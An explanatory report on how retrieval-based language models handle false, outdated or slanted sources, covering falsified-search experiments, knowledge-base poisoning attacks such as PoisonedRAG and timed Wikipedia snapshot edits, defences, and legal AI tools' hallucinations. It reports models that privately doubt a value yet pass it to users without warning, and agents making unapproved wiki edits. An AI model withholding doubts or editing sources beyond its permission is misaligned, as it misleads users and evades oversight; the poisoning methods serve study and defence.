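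The experiment also made the false information hard to reject, because the program falsified follow-up searches too. A model that checked its first result never found a source with the right answer. If several search results agree about a fact that changes every few months, a model should probably believe them over its own memory.

That excuse doesn't apply to facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after seeing the false results. Adoption was lower for facts that never change (60%) than for fast-changing ones (77%), but most of that difference seems to come from which questions the models could already answer. On questions they could answer alone, the override rate was 54% for facts that never change and 56% for fast-changing ones, so whether the answer could have changed apparently had little effect.

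How a falsehood reaches the model can also matter. Yang and colleagues put the falsified passages directly into the prompts of six of the models under a "context" heading, as ordinary RAG does. The models adopted 83% of the plausible values, up from 75%, perhaps partly because they could not search again. The effect was reversed for arithmetic, where the models adopted 40% of the wrong numbers when a code tool returned them, but only 4% when the same numbers appeared under a context heading.

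### Doubts that stay out of the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang and colleagues examined this text in runs where the model had gone on to adopt a plausible false value. They looked for statements that a result seemed wrong and for any mention of the right value, then checked whether the final answer warned the user. Two Qwen models made their full reasoning available:

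| Model and tool | Runs | Questioned a result | Mentioned the right value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 731 | 50% | 18% | 1 run |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 670 | 59% | 29% | 0 runs |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 355 | 88% | 73% | 0 runs |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 173 | 96% | 64% | 12 runs |

This is the most direct evidence so far about honesty, which includes disclosing doubts. If a model writes that a value looks wrong but gives it to the user without comment, it has withheld something the user needed to know, even if it eventually decided to trust the source.

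This doesn't show that the model knew the right answer and lied. The count of questioned results includes complaints about rounding or formatting, and a mention of the right value counts even if the model then rejected it. A model might remember one chancellor but reason that the search results are more recent, which is a sensible way to settle the conflict. Written reasoning also may not reflect what determined the answer. Another language model assigned the labels, and when people checked a sample of the search runs, about one in six of its "questioned a result" labels was wrong.

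The override rate can't resolve the question either. It relies on what a model answered before it saw the false results, and those results may have changed its belief. As with MASK, a fair test would involve asking the model a neutral question while the results are still in its context.

The case that models are dishonest is strongest in arithmetic, where no recent news could justify changing an answer. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activations, recorded just after the code tool returned a number. With an AUROC of at least 0.993, it almost perfectly separated correct numbers from wrong ones that a model went on to accept. The models contained information about the error, though they may have been unable to use it. The researchers didn't run this test on search results, which are more like a knowledge base.

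Evidence from other companies' models is weaker because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of the reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 519 runs produced only 43 summaries. Of these, 27 included doubts about a search result, but the model never warned the user. For the two GPT models, only 9% to 15% of summaries included such doubts. Their reasoning may have contained fewer doubts, or the summaries may have left them out.

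Across all the models and both tools, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which included a warning in 53% of such answers after a search. It adopted plausible falsehoods as often as the average model (68%), so it was no more truthful, but it was considerably more honest about its doubts. Evidently, a fairly small model can give such warnings.

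### Instructions and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried adding one instruction to the prompt of six models, with these results for search:

| Instruction | Accuracy with true results | Adoption of plausible false values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| If they conflict, search again for independent evidence | 94.2% | 70.0% |
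| If evidence conflicts, tell the user | 93.3% | 72.0% |

The rates in the last column cover slightly different questions. On questions where a model received the false value both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points when the instruction was to compare, 4.0 when it was to search again and 2.9 when it was to tell the user.

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of falsehoods the most, by 5.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were true. Even if every avoided falsehood became a right answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3) = 38% of results were false. Hardly any curated knowledge base has that high a share of false results. But nearly all of the loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 72%, probably because it often stopped searching. The instruction barely lowered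 the accuracy of the other five models.

Searching again had no measurable downside, so it seems the safest default. It might work better in practice than it did here, because a real second search can find a source that nobody has falsified. The instruction to tell the user is the most relevant to honesty, but Yang and colleagues report its effect on accuracy and adoption, not how often the model warned users.

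Labels on the search results did little to stop models from adopting false values. When every result was labelled "low" reliability and models were instructed to consider the label, they still adopted 70% of the false values, compared with 75% when the label was "high". Naming the source made even less difference, with adoption at 72% for results labelled Wikipedia and 71% for those labelled X. The labels had no clear effect when models were not instructed to consider them.

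This is discouraging for people who carefully record doubt in knowledge bases, because a model that repeats a value marked as unreliable may also repeat a Wikidata statement marked as deprecated. It would be safer for software to remove such statements before they reach the model, unless the user asks about them.

### Using the model's own confidence

Another remedy is to give the source less weight when the model is confident in its own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) provided early evidence for this in *ClashEval*. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied each question with a document in which they had altered the answer. Some changes were slight and others absurd, such as turning Miami into "Miameme".

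The less probability a model had assigned to its original answer, the more likely it was to adopt the document's version. Models were also less likely to adopt large errors than small ones. In one question, the correct maximum dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o originally answered 20 mg. It adopted the document's figure when this was altered to 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the figure was altered to 300 mg. Its own answer was also wrong, so rejecting a false source doesn't guarantee a true answer. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by using the model's probabilities to choose between its answer and the document's.

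The study's best-known result is that models abandoned correct answers for false ones "over 60% of the time". That was true of GPT-4o (61%) and GPT-3.5 (63%), but Claude Opus did so only 31% of the time. The models made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong first answer when the document was right, in only 4% to 7% of cases.

All six models are long out of date. The four larger models in the 2026 study had lower override rates than GPT-4o, even though the false values they were given were all plausible. This may reflect some improvement, but the questions and methods differed too much to measure it.

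### Outdated passages next to current ones

In these experiments the model saw no source with the right answer, but a collection that keeps old pages may return the outdated value and the current one together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onwards. Software found sentences in which a fact had changed, and a language model turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one.

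They tested three open models on 10,000 of these questions. A right answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the prompt, they included the current date and each document's date, and instructed the model to prefer the latest information.

Adding an outdated passage lowered performance by at least 20%, even when the model also had the current one. One score fell to −2.77%, slightly worse than answering "I don't know" every time. The models did worse when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing relevant. They gave confident wrong answers from the old passages, whereas they tended to reply "unknown" or "unsure" when they had nothing relevant.

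The models are from 2024 and have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so current models may handle dates better. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that a date beside a fact, such as the year of Rome's population figure, is enough.

### When search results conflict or don't help

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which a Google search returns conflicting answers or no correct answer, so the problems occurred naturally rather than being planted. DeepSeek-R1 got 22.4% right from memory but only 11.0% when the researchers pasted search results into its prompt.

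The average combines a large loss where the model already knew the answer with a small gain where it knew nothing. With search, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 36% to 15% on questions whose answers had last changed before 2024, but rose from 0% to 5% on questions about 2025.

Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results do more damage than conflicting ones. The difference is small for DeepSeek-R1, which lost 11.8 points on questions with unhelpful results and 11.1 on those with conflicting ones. Search was only part of the problem, since the model got only 49% right even when it received just the documents that supported the right answer.

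GPT-5, which ran its own searches, did much better. Its accuracy rose from 38% without search to 64% with it, and from 15% to 43% on the 111 hardest questions. These scores are more than a year old, and the researchers chose the hardest questions because several earlier models had failed them on every attempt, so the results don't predict how a current assistant would do on ordinary questions. But they suggest that a capable model that controls its own searches can benefit from a messy source that would mislead a weaker one.

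### Does slant pass into the answer?

A slanted source can be entirely true, so a model can't detect the slant by checking facts. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave a model a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event for each of 1,907 questions about US news.

To trace which information reached the answer, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer each question from one article at a time and split these answers into about 71,400 separate facts. Software then marked about 5,200 of these facts as slanted, meaning that only one side reported them and including them could sway readers. People agree only moderately about such judgements, and the software's judgements matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's.

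Eight models compared on 500 questions passed on between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts from each side. Every model reproduced a larger share of each side's slanted facts than of the other facts. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, included 54% to 66% of the slanted facts but only 37% of the rest. The models seem to amplify slant mildly, perhaps because slanted details tend to be vivid. But the percentages for slanted and other facts cover somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

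The evidence that models favour one side is weaker than the study's summary implies. In the main test, four models reproduced slanted facts from right-leaning articles more often than from centrist ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and several newer models reproduced slanted facts from centrist articles most often.

In two model families, the larger version, with about ten times as many parameters, reproduced more slanted facts from all three sides. Telling models to be neutral made slanted facts a slightly smaller part of the answer, while training them to avoid slant cut that part by two thirds or more. But the trained models did this mainly by including far fewer facts. Llama 2's coverage of the other facts fell from 45% to 23%, and it reproduced a larger share of the slanted ones than before.

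These models had a balanced set of articles, whereas a slanted knowledge base would supply mostly one side. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test closer to this case. It uses one knowledge base of liberal statements, another of conservative statements, and neutral questions about the same topics. The model must choose between a liberal and a conservative answer, which makes slant easy to score but rules out a balanced reply that may be the most honest one.

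Lai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which documents containing stereotypes amplified social bias in the answers. To reduce the slant of its sources, a model would have to add facts they omit or leave out details they emphasise. Ordinary instructions to answer from the sources discourage adding facts, and standard training does not reward leaving details out.

### Models that ignore the evidence

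Models can also fail in the opposite way, by relying on memory when they have good evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) studied agents that answer hard questions through many rounds of searching. More than half of the agents' queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

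They then removed all the documents that supported the right answers, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. On average, six models solved 26.1% of the questions without search and 6.2% when they could search only the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* concludes that agents tend to abandon correct initial guesses when a search doesn't confirm them. That is a fair reading, but it means the agents didn't simply stick to what they already believed. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from refusals. An agent that started with only a guess, searched for support and then declined to answer became less accurate but arguably more honest.

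Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so that models would have to search for the answers rather than remember them. No model solved more than 2% of the questions without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp, an older test of hard-to-find facts. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. Much of the models' apparent search skill on BrowseComp therefore seems to have been prior knowledge.

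Models readily repeat false sources but also neglect true ones, and the tasks in which they do so differ in how plainly the source gives the answer. In the experiments with falsified results, the passages stated a value that directly answered the question. In the long searches, an agent had to recognise that a document was relevant and combine it with others, and pursuing its own guess was often easier. A knowledge base usually returns short, direct statements, so a model that looks up a single fact is probably more likely to repeat a false entry than to ignore a true one. For questions that require several entries, ignoring true entries may be the bigger problem.

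## Deliberate attacks on knowledge bases

In the experiments on false sources, researchers altered the passages themselves just before the model read them. A real attacker has to get a false entry into the base, keep it there until the system reads or copies it, make the search return it for the intended question, and get the model to repeat it. If w, s, r and a are the chances of passing these four stages, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, an attempt changes an answer with probability

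P = w × s × r × a

Most published attack studies measure only r and a. They start with the false text already in the base, which sets w and s to 1, so their success rates apply only after an attacker has put it there.

Knowledge bases vary greatly in who can change them. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia and Wikidata, although administrators lock some pages. Only a committee can change a clinical guideline, so an outsider would have to deceive its members, recruit an insider or break into a server. Anyone who can alter the source documents for an automatically built graph, such as GraphRAG's, can alter the graph.

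An attacker can also plant an instruction instead of a fact, hoping the model will obey it. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for medical systems that retrieve documents. False facts are harder to filter out than instructions because they look like everything else in the knowledge base.

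### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers picked 100 questions and a wrong answer to each, such as Tim Cook for the chief executive of OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write five short texts supporting each wrong answer, then added these to a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 had answered 70% of the questions correctly before the attack. Afterwards, it gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of them. With a full copy of English Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

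The size of the collection offers little protection because the model never receives most of it. The system passed on only the five passages most similar to the question, and about 96% of those were planted, so usually every passage the model received supported the wrong answer. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), *PoisonedRAG*'s attack works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the right answer. Retrieving more passages therefore helps, but on another set of questions the attack still succeeded 41% of the time when the system retrieved 50, probably because few of the genuine passages contained the answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* also introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text per question.

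An operator might not notice such an attack. The planted texts turned up in searches for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers to those questions changed. The results of a routine accuracy test would look normal unless the test included a targeted question.

The grading slightly overstated the attack's success against cautious models, because it counted any reply that contained the wrong answer, even one that cast doubt on it. When Zou and colleagues graded replies by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, so at most a few replies can have expressed such doubt. The model therefore asserted nearly all the wrong answers, and the text it had retrieved supported them.

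### Does it still work?

The original test left out a common component, the reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added one that they had trained only on harmless documents. They also attached the user's question to every candidate passage, which cancelled an advantage that many planted texts get from containing the question. These are the success rates against Llama 3 8B on 500 questions:

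| What the attacker planted | No reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*'s texts | 73% | 35% |
| The false statements without the question | 37% | 28% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 67% | 2% |
| CorruptRAG's single text, two versions | 85–86% | 3–27% |

The reranker almost eliminated planted instructions and removed most of the benefit of tailoring a text to the search software. But more than a quarter of the ordinary false statements still succeeded, and a reranker cannot detect that a relevant, fluent passage is untrue. The study also includes a stronger attack designed to account for the reranker, so the protection will be weaker against a well-informed attacker.

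Neither study tested a current frontier model. Llama 3 8B is a small, old model that answered only 33% of these questions correctly without an attack, and *PoisonedRAG*'s models are older still. The larger models in the earlier experiments repeated about half of the plausible false values they received, which suggests that the rate at which models repeat false values has fallen but is still far from zero.

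Letting the model search repeatedly also helped. When *PoisonedRAG* tested an agent that could do this, the attack succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the question set.

### Poisoning a graph

*RAG Safety* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic study of poisoning in systems that retrieve from knowledge graphs. In such an attack, false triples divert the chain of statements that a system follows to its answer. The study's examples of existing graphs include Wikidata and SNOMED CT, a medical terminology. An outsider could realistically start an attack by adding a false triple to Wikidata, but not to SNOMED CT, which the public can't edit.

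Graphs that software builds from text resist ordinary poisoning fairly well. *KEPo* (2026) explains that a conventional planted text usually produces a cluster with few links to the rest of the graph, so the search ranks it low. Simple false statements also do not change the paths between existing facts.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reached the same conclusion but also found a new weakness. Many answers depend on the same links, so one planted text can affect several questions at once. The attack introduced in *KEPo* uses an invented history of a fact, with the false value as the most recent one. This might be especially effective against a model that has learned to prefer recent information.

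*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports an attack that produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer more than 93% of the time. Another attack, meant to damage the graph in general, cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by altering less than 0.05% of the source text, which would be fewer than 500 words in a collection of a million.

The attacker in that study can reword documents before the system processes them. This is plausible for documents from a wiki or the web, but much less so for a company's internal files. In a graph, a triple extracted from a tampered page looks the same to users as one from a textbook unless the software keeps a link to the source.

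### Timing an edit to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, so a system that reads the live site has little time to pick up a false edit. But many developers work from snapshots, complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes regularly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) points out that a false edit has to last only until the software copies the page. The snapshot then keeps the edit even if editors later remove it from the site.

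The Foundation copied English Wikipedia twice a month, and each copy took nearly a day. The software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so outsiders could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Roughly 32% of the reversals in the researchers' data happened more than an hour after the edit.

From these figures, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits could get into a snapshot. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller ones were often more exposed because their snapshots were easier to predict.

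An attacker could realistically have this access, since anyone can edit. The 6.5% figure is less certain because Carlini and colleagues made no edits, for ethical reasons, and inferred it from how long other people's reverted edits had lasted between January 2021 and June 2022. Bans and limits on editing speed would lower the figure, and repeated attempts would raise it. A subtle falsehood might also last longer than the edits in the data, since someone had noticed those.

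Their main concern was training data, but a retrieval system that loads a snapshot has the same weakness, so 6.5% is a rough value for the two stages that *PoisonedRAG* left out. If all five planted passages went into one article in one edit, the chance of success would be about 0.065 × 0.95, or 6%, instead of 95%. But a long edit that makes the same false claim five times would probably attract attention. If the attacker spread the passages over five articles and each had an independent 6.5% chance, at least three would get through only about once in 400 attempts.

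Six percent per attempt is still too high if an attacker can try many questions. The error may also last far longer than the edit did, because old copies stay in use. Researchers in the confidence experiments were still using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in 2026.

### False entries that reached the public

On May 31, 2018, Google's information panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among the party's ideologies. According to Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), Google said that vandalised information had got past its checks, and the Wikimedia Foundation confirmed that the panel had used a vandalised version of a Wikipedia article.

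Press accounts differ on how long the edit lasted. Poynter (2018) reported that someone added the word that morning and it was gone within a minute, but Google had apparently copied the page before then. *Google blames Wikipedia for linking California GOP to Nazism* (2018) instead reported two such edits in the same week, the first lasting almost a week. Quartz also found an edit that had lasted several days, and thought Google could have displayed it for up to a week after copying it.

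The longer-lived edit is the more likely source, because Google wouldn't have had to copy the page in exactly the right minute. The Foundation said the word wasn't visible to readers in the article's text, which may explain why nobody removed it sooner. Google removed the word from its panel soon after Vice News asked about it, but it's unclear from the reports how long it had been there.

Google told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that appear in its panels are not vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated that 2.5% of all daily edits are vandalism. If the two figures are comparable, Wikipedia's editors and Google together remove at least 96% of vandalism before it reaches a panel. However, both figures come from the organisations themselves, and the articles behind panels may attract more or less vandalism than average.

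A similar case in April 2017 involved a voice assistant. The Verge and other outlets reported that a Burger King television advert asked Google Home speakers what a Whopper was. The speakers read out the opening of Wikipedia's Whopper article, which an account apparently belonging to a Burger King executive had rewritten about a week earlier to sound like advertising. Other people then edited the article, at one point listing cyanide as an ingredient. Within about three hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advert.

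In both cases the falsehood was obvious and the subject was prominent, so people noticed quickly. Errors on obscure subjects can last much longer. Poynter mentions an invented Wikipedia article that lasted a decade before editors deleted it in 2015. Known incidents are therefore a biased sample, and false entries probably last longer than those incidents suggest.

AI agents have begun to edit as well. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the Foundation had found unapproved attempts by OpenAI's agents to edit Wikipedia. Some of the edits were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The report does not suggest that the agents meant to plant false facts, but the Foundation warned that agents could make misleading edits on a large scale, which volunteers would have to find and undo.

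A wiki without active volunteers has no such protection. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the site as abandoned and says that thousands of agents used it to trade answers to a timed test. A developer who treats every wiki as a curated source may therefore rely on some that nobody maintains.

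### Organised editing

Organised groups want their edits to last, unlike vandals, who are often content with a brief joke. The clearest case is the Croatian-language Wikipedia, which a group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020, according to an assessment commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation and published in 2021. Under their control, articles leaned towards nationalist views, including on Croatia's fascist wartime regime.

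Links to governments are harder to prove. In September 2021, BBC News reported that the Foundation had banned seven editors in mainland China and removed special powers from 12 others. The Foundation cited infiltration and threats to other editors, but didn't accuse the Chinese state of organising it. In January 2023, The Guardian reported that two rights groups had accused Saudi Arabia's government of infiltrating Wikipedia. The Foundation had banned 16 editors in the region a month earlier but disputed the groups' account.

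Other groups attack knowledge bases for money. In 2015, volunteers blocked 381 accounts connected to a scheme to charge businesses and individuals for publishing or protecting articles about them.

These cases are a bigger problem for language models than the Google panel's brief error, because a slanted article may contain nothing false for a model to reject. The investigations didn't examine chatbots, so the effect on their answers is unknown. But the incentive to slant articles is growing. Wilmot (2026) argues in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that Wikipedia's influence on AI answers has galvanised its critics, including governments.

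### How much curation protects

In *PoisonedRAG*, the attack succeeded about as often on a collection of web documents (91%) as on one from Wikipedia (97%). Once false text is in the knowledge base and ranks well in searches, the quality of the other entries offers little protection. Curation has to keep false entries out or remove them before the system copies them.

| | Closed guideline collection | Open wiki | Open web |
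|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider must do | Deceive or recruit an insider, or break in | Make an edit that lasts | Publish a page that ranks well |
| Who can correct it | The publisher | Almost any reader | Usually only the site's owner |
| Record of changes | Dated editions | Every edit, with its time and account | Often none |
| Likely life of a false entry | Until someone reports it or a new edition appears | Minutes if obvious, years if subtle | No limit |

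A closed collection is the safest against outsiders, but a false entry that gets in could do more damage there. A guideline may cover each question in a single passage, so nothing else in the collection contradicts the planted version, and the answer cites a respected institution. An open wiki lets far more people insert false claims and far more people correct them, which makes articles with many readers safer but leaves unwatched ones more exposed. Anyone can publish a false page on the open web, but on popular questions it has to compete with many other pages.

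Curated bases can also help detect attacks on the model itself. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attacker who puts medical misinformation into a model's training text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the text significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, and standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the problem. Checking the models' claims against a biomedical knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

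This is a strong argument for curation, because the graph stayed reliable after the training text had become unreliable. But the check also raises false alarms. The paper's abstract reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were right. That implies that about one in five flags was a false alarm. The check would probably also flag a new treatment that the graph doesn't yet contain, and it works only if the attacker can't edit the graph.

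### What the defences cost

Provenance checks admit a passage only if the operator knows where it came from and trusts the source. They reduce coverage. If a system used only Wikidata statements with a reference, it would lose the 28% that have none, most of which are probably true. An attacker can also add a reference, so the operator has to check what the reference says and who published it, which is much more work.

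Review delays give editors time to catch bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that on English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share caught from 50% to 90%. Most facts change too rarely for a one-day delay to matter much. If an office changes hands every four years, its entry would be wrong on about 0.07% of days. But the delay would make the knowledge base useless for share prices or election-night results.

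Copying articles in random order would be even easier, since a snapshot already took nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues calculated that spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles from a single malicious edit timed for the snapshot, though not from an attacker who keeps restoring the edit with new accounts.

Judging sources by whether they agree can discard a lot of good material. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters that screen passages before the model reads them. One filter, which looks for contradictions among the retrieved passages, discarded 42% of the clean ones.

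Suppose each answer is in only one passage. With the values used earlier, losing 42% of those passages would cut right answers from 62% to 41% and raise wrong ones from 15.3% to 20.6%, because the model would have to guess more often. Suppose also that the filter caught every planted text, and that every planted text would otherwise have produced a wrong answer. Even then, the filter would reduce errors only if attackers had targeted more than (20.6 − 15.3) / (100 − 15.3) = 6.3% of the questions people ask. A bank or a ministry might face that rate of attack on a few sensitive subjects, but a general assistant probably wouldn't.

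Other filters discard less but may catch less than their published results suggest. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, discarded only 0.3% of clean passages, but it missed all of *PoisonedRAG*'s original texts, which are fluent. Another filter, RAGuard, missed 19% of those texts. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted each text's copy of the target question, RAGuard missed 76%, and the search still found 93% of the edited texts.

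RAGuard had apparently learned to rely on a quirk of the test's planted texts. At least eight of 21 published evaluations of defences used planted texts with the same quirk, and 12 didn't report how many clean passages the filter discarded at the setting its developers would use. A defence with a high detection rate may therefore miss planted texts that lack the quirk, discard many clean passages, or both.

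Signed snapshots protect against tampering after publication. The publisher computes a short code from the file and signs it, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it hasn't changed. But the snapshot can become outdated, because any correction breaks the match until the publisher signs a new version. Carlini and colleagues checked such codes for a 2018 collection of web images. Of the 2.9 million images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched exactly. A strict check would have discarded the rest, although resizing an image or changing its file format is enough to break a match.

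A signature also doesn't show whether the content was sound when the publisher signed it. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest holding each snapshot for a while and applying only corrections from trusted editors before release. This would have removed the word "Nazism", but it would not have helped with the Croatian Wikipedia, where the trusted editors were themselves slanting the articles.

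## Tests of finished products and their citations

The company behind a finished product chooses the model, the sources, the search software and the instructions, and usually publishes little about any of them. Researchers can only ask the product questions and check its answers. This shows the errors that users encounter, but rarely which component caused them.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States, and professional editors maintain their databases of cases, statutes and commentary. From late 2023, both companies sold AI assistants that search these databases. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

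Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products in spring 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They collected 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, so that they couldn't pick questions the products were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, such as those on the bar exam, and 70 concerned law that differs between places or has changed. The rest asked for simple facts or contained a false premise.

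The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a source. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
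|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Searching a narrow source evidently doesn't guarantee good answers. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often lacked the material for an answer. It hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong. The Japanese cancer chatbot that searched a single curated site also declined often, but the answers it did give were good.

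All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the prompt told GPT-4 to cite cases from memory and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained one. Length therefore seems to explain less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

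### Accurate databases, wrong answers

The products showed which documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could suggest causes for the errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. Westlaw's search often found useful documents that the model then misread.

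In a case about the virtual world *Second Life*, the court described the announcement by the company behind it that it would recognise users' intellectual property. Westlaw's assistant presented that announcement as the court's own decision. In another answer, it said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. The Nebraska case didn't mention the US Supreme Court decision. The cases in the database were accurate, so correcting the database would not have prevented either mistake.

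A case law database can also mislead even when its records are accurate. It should keep an overruled decision, since the court did write it, but a lawyer who relies on that decision will get the law wrong. Editors therefore add warning flags to such cases, much as Wikidata's editors mark statements as deprecated. When asked about searches of cars whose drivers can't produce identification, Lexis+ AI described an older California case as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

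More troublingly, Westlaw's product sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case that editors had marked with a red flag. If so, the software dropped the citation but kept the claim, and users lost the easiest way to discover the problem. A safer design would exclude the flagged rule before the model writes, or show the flag beside the rule.

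### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests of the Westlaw product found about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company thought the Stanford study found more errors because it included types of questions customers rarely ask.

Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions don't represent everyday use, so 33% isn't an estimate of the error rate a typical lawyer would see. But the products also hallucinated often on general research questions, so unusual questions can't explain the whole difference between their figure and Thomson Reuters's. Thomson Reuters published neither its test questions nor its definition of an accurate answer. If it didn't count correct statements with the wrong citation as errors, for instance, its accuracy figure would be higher for that reason alone.

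In a statement carried by infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters also objected that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for research into primary law. That is a fair response to the product's low accuracy, though the company had marketed the underlying collection for general legal research. The company had also refused the researchers access to the Westlaw product three times, and granted it only after they released their first results.

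A LexisNexis executive told Artificial Lawyer that the company's data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024)). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis explained that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". This can be true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a product could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be free of hallucinations. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

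### Newer evidence from law

The journal version by Magesh and colleagues (2025) gives the same main results, but the products have changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates Lexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a lawyer from a drug-trafficking appeal after he admitted using AI to prepare two briefs (*United States v. Farris*, 2026). Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* identifies the tool as CoCounsel. The judges could find no authority containing the briefs' quotations or anything similar, according to the part of the opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. One brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence it had upheld. The case shows that invented quotations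 can reach a court through a product built on a curated database, but not how often this happens.

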